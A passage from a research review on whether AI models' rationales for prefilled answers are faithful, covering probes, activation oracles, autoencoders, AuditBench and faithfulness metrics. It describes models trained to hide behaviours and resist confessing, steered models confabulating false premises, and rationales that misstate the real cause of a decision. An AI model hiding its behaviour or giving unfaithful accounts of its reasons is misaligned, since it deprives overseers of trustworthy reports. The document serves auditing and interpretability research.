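In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to the easier questions, the many-token probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In one response, the model wrote that it needed to "recall" the term "New World Order" and went through the options three times, although the probe was confident of the answer throughout. On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. An answer prefill that skips the reasoning would be a poor choice for such questions, because the model would have to justify an answer it had not yet worked out.

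### Two kinds of bad rationale

Steered models in the first study invented a premise for their wrong answer or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, one wrote that he "is a basketball player" and used this to support its new answer. GPT-5 mini, which judged the reasoning, found both faults in some responses, and these became more common as the steering got stronger.

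*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports similar behaviour in models from three families, which confabulated reasoning for the answer they were steered towards. The researchers found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

Both faults could occur after "Reject, because". The loan model might output a rationale that cites missed payments not mentioned in the application, or one that says the income is good and the debts are small, so the risk is too high. A researcher could catch the first by checking the application and the second by reading the sentence. But if the applicant does have high debt, "the debt is high" would pass both checks, even though it is unfaithful because debt never changes this model's answer.

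### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only the property its labels describe, so a researcher has to suspect that the postcode matters before training a probe for it. A rationale can name a factor nobody had thought of. To get the same advantage from activations, researchers can use two newer methods that turn them into text.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives activations alongside the words of its prompt. Training it requires questions with known answers, so researchers use conversations whose instructions they can see. For example, a user might tell a model to include quantum mechanics in its next reply. The oracle receives activations from that conversation but not its text, and learns to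 answer questions about how the assistant will behave.

Oracles can invent answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out that oracles' answers also come without any measure of confidence. They tested oracles on models trained to hide a secret word. The most accurate approach was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one, but this again requires the researcher to know what to look for.

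A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

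‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

so the verbaliser earns a reward for any text that lets the reconstructor get close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect recovery. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The verbaliser still made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about level during training. For example, given activations from a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific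 details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, because they could compare those with the passage but had no such check for claims about the model's own thinking.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. Suppose a verbaliser describes the loan model's activation as "an applicant with a favoured postcode, which decides the case". The reconstructor might need only the first half. Changing the second half to "which the model ignores" might hardly affect the reconstruction score, but it would make the explanation wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that reconstruction is nevertheless the main criterion users of these systems apply.

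A verbaliser's text may not come from the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that existing tests of such systems can be solved from the conversation alone, and that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the loan model has also learned that lenders talk about income, so it could mention income for that reason, as the loan model might after "Approve, because".

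Steering offers a better test than reconstruction. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbaliser's text partway through a rhyme suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered Claude with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time. For the loan model, a researcher could change "favoured postcode" to "unfavoured postcode" in the text and see whether the answer changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits establish a causal connection, but not that the model has the belief or plan that the text describes.

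### Prefilling and activation tools in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it.

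The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess, with or without a prefill. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions, once with prefills and once without. When it succeeded, another model rewrote the reply to remove the admission, and the researchers trained the models on the rewritten replies. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and it ended each run by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

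| Tools the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, writing as the user, or continuing plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Many prefills written by an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Many user-turn prompts written by an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Many plain-text openings written by an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Plain prefilling made almost no difference, partly because the agent often prefilled words that the model would probably have written anyway. In the more successful version, the auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 combinations of instructions, question and prefill at a time, and the agent saw all the replies. Some of the gain may come from the number and variety of the prompts rather than from prefilling. AuditBench can't separate these effects because it has no condition in which the auxiliary model writes as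 many ordinary questions.

The five tools that read or altered activations were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Cleaned-up replies | +6.7 points |
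| Conversations | Cleaned-up replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Cleaned-up replies and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Cleaned-up replies and penalties | −3.8 points |

The batches of prefills and other prompts also helped mainly with models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations with penalties for confessing, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points.

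The tools made a large difference on an easier model, which was trained on documents, without the penalties, and was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with many prefills.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The agent could use a hint to steer the auxiliary model's prefills, but its readings from the oracle, the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens always came from the same 50 general prompts, so it couldn't use those tools to examine a reply that looked suspicious. In the loan case, a researcher would want to read the activations from the application in question.

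AuditBench also requires an agent only to name a behaviour, not to explain a decision. An agent investigating the loan model would succeed if one of its ten guesses was "favours certain postcodes". It could arrive at that guess by submitting applications and looking at the answers, even if every rationale it elicited mentioned only income. The results therefore show whether prefilling helps an investigation, but not whether any particular rationale is faithful.

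### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of particular replies. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's replies to mostly real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 replies. When an investigating agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

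The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a certain edit would substantially change how often Gemma did something. A second agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use a tool that read Gemma's activations. The table shows the AUC, which measures how well the estimates separate true claims from false ones.

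| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Claude took the readings into account, but they misled it about as often as they helped. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, so Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

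The tools usually described both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but rarely connected them. Among 479 true claims, the autoencoder's text explicitly said in only three cases that the feature caused the behaviour.

Earlier studies found the same kinds of tool useful on models with trained-in secrets, such as those of Cywiński and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where an agent can read it. The loan applicant's postcode, for example, is in the application, so a tool that reported "favoured postcode" would add little unless it also indicated that the postcode determined the decision.

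The agents could read activations but not change them, because steering would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result is not evidence against steering as a causal check. Most of the behaviours were also simpler than those Anthropic examines with such tools before it releases a model. Karvonen and colleagues still advise in their summary of the work that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

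They also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own replies, using yes-or-no questions without a prefill. Qwen3-8B learned to do this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so Qwen's success was not evidence of privileged access.

An answer prefill would at least supply the connection the tools leave out. If Gemma had to continue from "I gave this range because", it would normally name a cause, which the predicting agent could use. Karvonen and colleagues didn't give their agents such rationales, but the claims in their study would make a good test of whether they help. The rationales would have to raise the AUC above the 0.814 that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved from the conversation alone.

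## What do the faithfulness tests measure, and which apply to a prefilled rationale?

Most faithfulness tests change the input and compare the model's explanation with the effect on its answer. In most of the studies below, the models wrote their own answers, so the tests need adapting for a rationale that follows a prefilled "Approve, because". The researcher has to let the model answer each changed application unaided, then prefill that answer. If a change makes the model reject and the researcher still prefills "Approve, because", the model will be justifying an answer it didn't give.

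### Inserting a word

If inserting a word into the input changes the model's answer, an explanation of the new answer should mention that word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into a test. Let f(x) be the answer to the input x, x′ the input with the words W inserted, and e′ the explanation the model gives for its answer to x′. The explanation fails if

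f(x′) ≠ f(x) and e′ mentions none of the words in W.

In one example, the model reads a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony orchestra, and has to judge the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the sentence might or might not be true. When the researchers added "blue" before "suit", the model answered that the sentence contradicted the description, which makes sense because the suit is black. But its explanation was that "a man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

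The researchers used small models they had trained to give answers and explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and words from a second model trained to find insertions that change the answer. For the worst-scoring model on each of three datasets, 37%, 52% and 59% of the inputs had an insertion that changed the answer but was missing from the explanation. The researchers caution that these are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. The test covers only inserted reasons, and a more thorough search would find more failures.

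The test is easy to apply to an answer prefill. Suppose the loan model scores an applicant with a good income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode at 0.3 and rejects the application. The researcher changes the postcode to a favoured one, and the model approves at 0.9. If the researcher then prefills "Approve, because", the rationale "the postcode is favoured" passes, but "the income is good" fails because the income was just as good when the model rejected the application.

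An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the explanation should still mention the word because inserting it changed the answer.

They also proposed building a new input from only the reasons in the explanation, which should produce the same answer if the explanation is faithful. An application that mentions only a good income scores 0.3 with the loan model, so the income rationale fails this test too, while a favoured postcode alone scores 0.6 and passes. Building such inputs is harder with ordinary text. For sentence inference, the researchers relied on explanations that followed set patterns, such as "X is the same as Y", and could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs.

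### Measuring changes in probability

Siegel and colleagues found two faults in the insertion test. It can count an insertion as important for raising an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not for raising it from 1% to 49%. A model can also get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation.

Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test, measures the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it:

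TVD = ½ · Σ_y |P(y | x) − P(y | x′)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. With only two answers, this is just the change in the probability of "Approve". The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A high score requires explanations to mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

The two tests can rank the same explanations differently. When Llama 2 70B answered first and then explained, its explanations left out 24.1% of the insertions that had changed the answer on a test of common sense, and 29.3% on sentence inference, so the common-sense explanations did better on the insertion test. But they did worse on the correlation test, with a correlation of only 0.083 compared with 0.411 on sentence inference. The common-sense explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question,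 so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

### Why length affects the score

The loan model shows how much a rationale can gain by mentioning every feature. Changing each of the three features in turn for each of the eight kinds of applicant gives 24 changed applications. The answer changes in all eight cases where the postcode was changed and in none of the other sixteen. The table shows how each of four styles of rationale would score if the model always used it.

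| What the rationale mentions | Changes that matter and are mentioned | Changes that don't matter but are mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 8 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 1 |
| Postcode and income | 8 of 8 | 8 of 16 | 0.5 |
| All three features | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 | None, since mentions never vary |
| Income | 0 of 8 | 8 of 16 | −0.5 |

The insertion test uses only the second column, so it can't distinguish the first three rows.

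In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in 75 models from 13 families. They proved that a model can score perfectly on the insertion test even if what it mentions is unrelated to what affects its answer. On the correlational test, the expected score of such a model is at most zero.

They also simplified the correlational test by recording only whether each insertion changed the answer, as in the table. This version doesn't need the model's probabilities, yet it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlational scores. If t is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, u is the share of other insertions that they mention, and k is the ratio of influential insertions to others, the correlation is

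√k · (t − u) / √[(tk + u) · ((1 − t)k + 1 − u)].

Under this formula, the score depends on how often insertions change the answer, a rate that has nothing to do with the explanations. Suppose a model mentions 90% of the insertions that matter and 10% of those that don't. If half of all insertions matter, it scores 0.80. On one of the study's datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, and at that rate the hypothetical model would score 0.30. When few insertions matter, most of the penalty comes from unnecessary mentions. The correlational tests therefore gave concise explanations higher scores than comprehensive ones, whereas the insertion test favors longer explanations.

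To remove this dependence, the researchers asked for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plotted t against u for each. The area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC, is 0.5 if the explanations contain no information about which insertions matter and 1 if they identify them perfectly. Within each family, larger models scored higher. The researchers note that these were common-sense tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also plausible. The loan model is a harder case because its real reason is embarrassing.

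Even large models fail on individual examples. Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed its answer from undecided (99.8% probability) to yes (93.8%). Its explanation, that sweeping the ground "implies he is outdoors", gives readers little reason to suspect that the added word changed the answer.

The wording of an answer prefill affects how many reasons the model gives, so a researcher could use one wording that calls for a single feature and another that calls for several. Comparing t and u for each wording would serve the same purpose as the length instructions in Siegel and colleagues' study.

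### Comparing what the answer and the rationale depend on

CC-SHAP doesn't require any edits to the input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, start by computing a Shapley value φⱼ for each input token j, which estimates how much that token contributes to the answer. They convert these values into shares,

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|,

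so that long and short texts are comparable. They then do the same for every token of the explanation and average the shares. This gives two lists of numbers, C(P) for the prediction and C(E) for the explanation, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

CC-SHAP = C(P) · C(E) / (|C(P)| |C(E)|).

The score ranges from −1 to 1. The shares cover only the original input, not any words added to elicit the explanation. This suits an answer prefill, because the researcher can ignore the prefill and compare how the application contributed to the unaided answer with how it contributed to the words after "because".

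For the applicant with a favoured postcode, a good income and high debt, the postcode contributes two-thirds of the loan model's score and income one-third. Suppose the words "the income is good" depend only on the income stated in the application, and "the postcode is favoured" only on the postcode. The income rationale then gets 0.45 and the postcode rationale 0.89. If the researcher explains the model's decision instead of its score, the income rationale gets 0 and the postcode rationale 1.

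CC-SHAP compares which parts of the input the answer and the rationale depend on, but it doesn't take into account what the rationale means. If a model decides an application by its postcode alone, the false rationale "the postcode played no part" might also depend only on the postcode. It would then score as well as the correct rationale.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and several older tests on eleven open models. On three tasks, the average CC-SHAP scores for explanations written after the answer ranged only from −0.19 to 0.25. The tests also gave widely different results. For Llama 2 7B on sentence inference, the share of explanations counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65% across the older tests.

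They argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, and no comparison of outputs would reveal this. This matters less for questions about behaviour, such as when a loan applicant asks what would have changed the decision, because the edit-based tests do examine behaviour. Finding out whether the rationale came from the same computation as the decision requires evidence from inside the model, such as Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of the parts that choosing and reporting rely on.

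### Asking for a change that would flip the answer

A model can also explain an answer by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different one. This kind of explanation is easy to check by making the change and asking the model again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, using models that are now old. In one example, Llama 2 70B rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for a small edit to the résumé that would change its answer, it replaced the degree with one in computer science. It then accepted the edited résumé in a new conversation.

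They also asked models to list or black out the words an answer depended on, then checked whether the models could still answer without them. The results varied by model and task. Llama 2 70B, for example, made successful edits only to film reviews, and its lists of important words worked only on two other tasks. The researchers concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general.

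The film reviews also show why a pass may be weak evidence. Most readers know that replacing "terrible" with "great" makes a review positive, so a model could make this edit without knowing anything specific about its own decisions. Madsen and colleagues accept that a model might pass by imitating human judgement in general, but they count its explanation as faithful because it still matches what the model does.

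Later studies made the check more demanding. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on six datasets, asking them to edit each input so that their answer would change to a specified one. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had to change a mathematics problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would become 25. The correct answer to its edited problem was 22, and the model answered 26. On mathematics problems like this, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time.

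They also found that the earlier conversation could distort the result. When Llama 3.3 70B edited descriptions of people to change its own predictions of their income, 67% of the edits worked in a new conversation, but 99% worked when the original answer and the request for an edit were still visible. A researcher testing a prefilled rationale should therefore remove both the prefill and the rationale before trying the edit.

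An edit that flips a model's answer may still be a poor explanation of that answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had each of seven models answer for every possible combination of features in small tables of people and houses, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer. When they asked only for a change that would flip the answer, an average of 97% of the models' edits in an income task worked, but the edits were often far larger than necessary. Asked how a house could be worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. When they asked for the smallest sufficient change, success on the income task fell to 36%, mostly because the edits were now too small.

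Both kinds of failure can occur with the loan model. An applicant with low debt, a poor income and an unfavoured postcode scores 0.1, and the smallest change that would lead to approval is a favoured postcode. A favoured postcode and a good income together would also lead to approval, but the change in income isn't needed. A good income alone would raise the score only to 0.4, so the model would still reject the applicant.

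Model size may help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters on film reviews and sentence inference. It defined faithfulness as the flip rate,

(number of edits that change the model's answer) / N,

where N is the number of inputs, and found that each doubling of model size went with an increase of 12 percentage points. The study of tables found no clear relationship with general ability, but all of its models were already fairly large, and it also required edits to be minimal.

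This check needs a prefill that elicits an edit, such as "Reject. The smallest change that would have led me to approve is", rather than "Approve, because". If the model approves the edited input, it has correctly described one fact about its behaviour, but a rationale elicited separately with "Reject, because" could still be wrong.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Instead of checking one edit, researchers can check whether a rationale helps someone predict the model's answers in general. In the method of Mayne and colleagues, an observer sees an input and the model's answer to it, then predicts the answer to a related input, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is Normalized Simulatability Gain:

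NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₁ is the observer's accuracy with the explanation and A₀ the accuracy without it. The score is 1 if the explanation allows perfect prediction, 0 if it doesn't help and negative if it misleads.

Suppose an observer has to predict the loan model's answers for all eight kinds of applicant, each equally likely. Knowing only that the model approved one person, the observer might guess "Approve" every time and be right about four of the eight. Given the rationale "the income is good", the observer would predict approval for everyone with a good income and again be right about four, so the NSG is 0. Given "the postcode is favoured", the observer would be right about all eight, so the NSG is 1.

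The score depends on which applicants are tested. Mayne and colleagues used related inputs that differed from the original in at most two features. If the original is the approved applicant with a favoured postcode, a good income and high debt, six of the eight kinds of applicant meet that limit. Guessing "Approve" is right for three of them, but the income rationale is right for only two, so its NSG is now −0.33. If everyone with a good income also had a favoured postcode, the score would rise instead, because the income rationale would predict every answer correctly. The test then could not show that the rationale was unfaithful.

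Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs from real data on subjects such as health, employment and moral dilemmas. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. The models' overall NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, but it varied widely between tasks. The average was 43% on a diabetes dataset and 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%.

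The share of explanations that misled all five observer models ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen3-0.6B. In the income task, changes to education and occupation were more likely to expose these explanations as misleading than changes to race or sex. The explanations in that task therefore seem to have misled observers more by failing to describe how the models used the most relevant facts than by hiding social bias.

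To test whether the explanations contained any self-knowledge, the researchers replaced them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. This is evidence of only a small advantage, since the other models' explanations still provided about 88% to 95% of the gain. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to examine their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about themselves during training.

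This comparison would be a useful control for prefilled rationales. A researcher could give another model the same application, answer and "because", then check whether its rationale helps an observer as much as the original model's does. NSG also suits an answer prefill because the observer sees the answer in both conditions, so the gain doesn't include information from the answer itself.

Some evidence suggests that rationales for a fixed answer can do well on such a test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, models answered general-knowledge questions and then justified their answers. These justifications improved a weaker observer's accuracy by about 32 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 16, slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. The gains depended on how the researchers had generated the related questions. They may also depend on the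 task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a separate study by the same researchers, used questions about Wikipedia passages and found a large advantage for reasoning written before the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues developed NSG partly because an older kind of test no longer worked on the best models. Researchers used to add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and check whether the model reported following it. Newer models mostly ignore such hints, so the test has little to detect, and Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NSG avoids this problem because even a very capable model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

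Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also used predictability as a training goal, rewarding models for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers. This improved detection of a hint's influence by about 35 points for hints like the one above. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points on a broader set of related questions, and the improvement did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. A model trained this way might therefore do well on the kind of change it was trained on and still give poor rationales for others.

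### Why corrupting the reasoning can't test a prefilled rationale

Some tests alter the model's explanation instead of its input. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model reason step by step and then give an answer. They cut the reasoning short, added a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with rows of dots, and checked whether the answer changed. They placed the altered reasoning in the model's turn and began its final reply with "The single, most likely answer is". This was a form of prefilling, but the answer came after the reasoning.

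The answers depended on the reasoning more in some tasks than in others. Removing all of the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers to algebra problems but fewer than 10% on three sets of science questions. If an answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model had probably reached it beforehand.

With an answer prefill, the answer comes before the rationale, so cutting or corrupting the rationale can't change the answer. A test that does either would give the same result for every rationale, whether it is "the postcode is favoured" or "the income is good".

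A researcher could add a new question after the altered rationale and prompt the model for a second decision. But this would test whether the rationale affects the second decision, not whether it explains the original one. The loan model might reject the application after the altered rationale "the income is too low", even though it had originally approved it because of the postcode.

These tests measure what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues themselves note that an explanation can be faithful even if the model wrote it after reaching its answer.

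### Using the tests with an answer prefill

| Test | Does it apply to an answer prefill? | What does a pass show? |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word and look for it in the rationale | Yes, if the prefill is the model's unaided answer to the edited input | The rationale mentions a factor that mattered, perhaps along with many that didn't |
| Rebuild the input from the stated reasons | Yes, if the reasons can stand alone as an input | The stated reasons are enough to produce the answer, though some may be unnecessary |
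| Correlate mentions with changes in the answer | Yes, with many edited inputs | Rationales mention influential factors more often than unimportant ones |
| CC-SHAP | Yes, if the researcher can obtain the model's probabilities | The answer and the rationale's wording depend on similar parts of the input |
| Ask for an edit that flips the answer, then try it | Only with a prefill that asks for an edit | The model can describe a change that flips its answer, perhaps a larger one than necessary |
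| Normalized Simulatability Gain | Yes, if the observer sees the input and answer in both conditions | The rationale helps predict other answers, though another model's rationale might help as much |
| Cut or corrupt the reasoning | No, because the answer comes before the rationale | For reasoning written before an answer, that the answer depends on it |

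## Which tests can tell a faithful rationale from a merely plausible one?

To check a faithfulness test, researchers need pairs of explanations where they already know which one is faithful. A good test gives the faithful one the higher score. Most existing tests checked this way did little better than guessing. The most reliable one needs reasoning written before the answer, so it can't check a rationale that follows a prefilled answer.

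### Diagnosticity

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, measured how often seven tests scored the faithful explanation higher. They call this rate diagnosticity, a term from earlier work on feature attribution. If u is the faithful explanation in a pair and v the unfaithful one, the diagnosticity of a test F is

D(F) = P(F(u) > F(v)).

Researchers estimate it by the share of pairs that the test ranks correctly. A test that gave out scores at random would get 0.5.

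Suppose a test ranks 54 of 100 pairs correctly. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.64. That interval includes 0.5, so the test may be no better than chance. With 540 correct out of 1,000, the interval would be about 0.51 to 0.57, which excludes chance. Even then, the test would be wrong about nearly half of the pairs, so it would be little help in judging a single rationale.

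The earlier work used random scores as its unfaithful explanations. Random words wouldn't serve the same purpose, because a test could succeed just by scoring English above gibberish.

### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava instead changed the facts that a model relies on. For example, they told one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer, then asked both whether she is a singer. Both copies should answer no. The rationale "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, although it sounds equally plausible for both. One could do the same with two loan models that approve the same applicant, one because of the postcode and the other because of the income.

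Besides this kind of fact-checking, there were three other tasks:

- In the analogies, the model had to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with France or Tonga. It could choose France because Athens and Paris are capitals, or just because they are cities in those countries. The researchers gave some countries a different capital in one copy, so that only the reason about cities still held.
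- In the counting task, the model had to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two for a model that believes a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture.
- Multi-step questions included whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The researchers changed Khan's sixteen children to seven in one copy and eleven in the other, both still more than Caesar's three.

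The main experiment made each change by stating the new fact in the prompt and asking the model to use it. It used explanations written to fit the changes instead of letting the models write their own. Each table cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Explanation comes | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | After the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
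| Predict the answer from the explanation | After the answer | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Insert a word | After the answer | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Cut the reasoning short | Before the answer | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Before the answer | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
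| Add a mistake | Before the answer | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Reword the reasoning | Before the answer | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | Before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Rewording was the most reliable test. It scored above 0.5 in all eight results, though only five were statistically significant. No test significantly beat chance on the multi-step questions. That task had only 200 pairs, so even the best score, 0.56, has an interval of about 0.49 to 0.63.

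Of the tests that suit an answer prefill, only CC-SHAP scored near or above 0.5. Its highest and lowest scores both came from the analogies, where they are hard to trust. To check that the edits had worked, the researchers measured how predictable each explanation was for the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. It was in nearly all the fact-checking cases, but in fewer than half of the analogies. The faithful explanation in an analogy pair was also always the one about cities, so a test that consistently rated one wording higher could score close to 1 or 0 whether or not it detected faithfulness. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP scored between 0.47 and 0.56 for explanations written after the answer.

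### Ties and continuous scores

Those two tests may have come out near zero because of ties, not because they scored unfaithful explanations higher. Zaman and Srivastava counted a pair as correct only if the faithful explanation scored strictly higher, and their design made ties very likely. In the insertion test, they had written both explanations to fit the edits, so neither was likely to mention the inserted word, and both would pass or fail together.

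The prediction test checked whether a small model could predict the answer when given the explanation and the same question. The explanations "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" both suggest that she is not a singer, and they lead to different predictions only for other questions, such as whether she is a lawyer. NSG uses other inputs, so the prediction test's near-zero results are not evidence against it.

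Ties also help explain why continuous scores did better than binary ones in all sixteen comparisons. The binary version of the dots test records only whether the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, and the result is often the same for both explanations. The continuous version measures how much the answer's probability changes, which nearly always gives them different scores. For Qwen on fact-checking, switching to the continuous version raised the test's diagnosticity from 0.008 to 0.824.

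Part of that improvement comes from counting ties as failures. For example, a binary test that ties on 90 of 100 pairs, ranks 8 correctly and ranks 2 incorrectly would have a diagnosticity of 0.08, even though it ranks 80% of the untied pairs correctly. If each tie counted as half a success, the test would score 0.53. Researchers should therefore report ties separately.

### Limits of the evidence on diagnosticity

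Most of these results come from models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and they did not consistently improve with larger models. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rewording test's score rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

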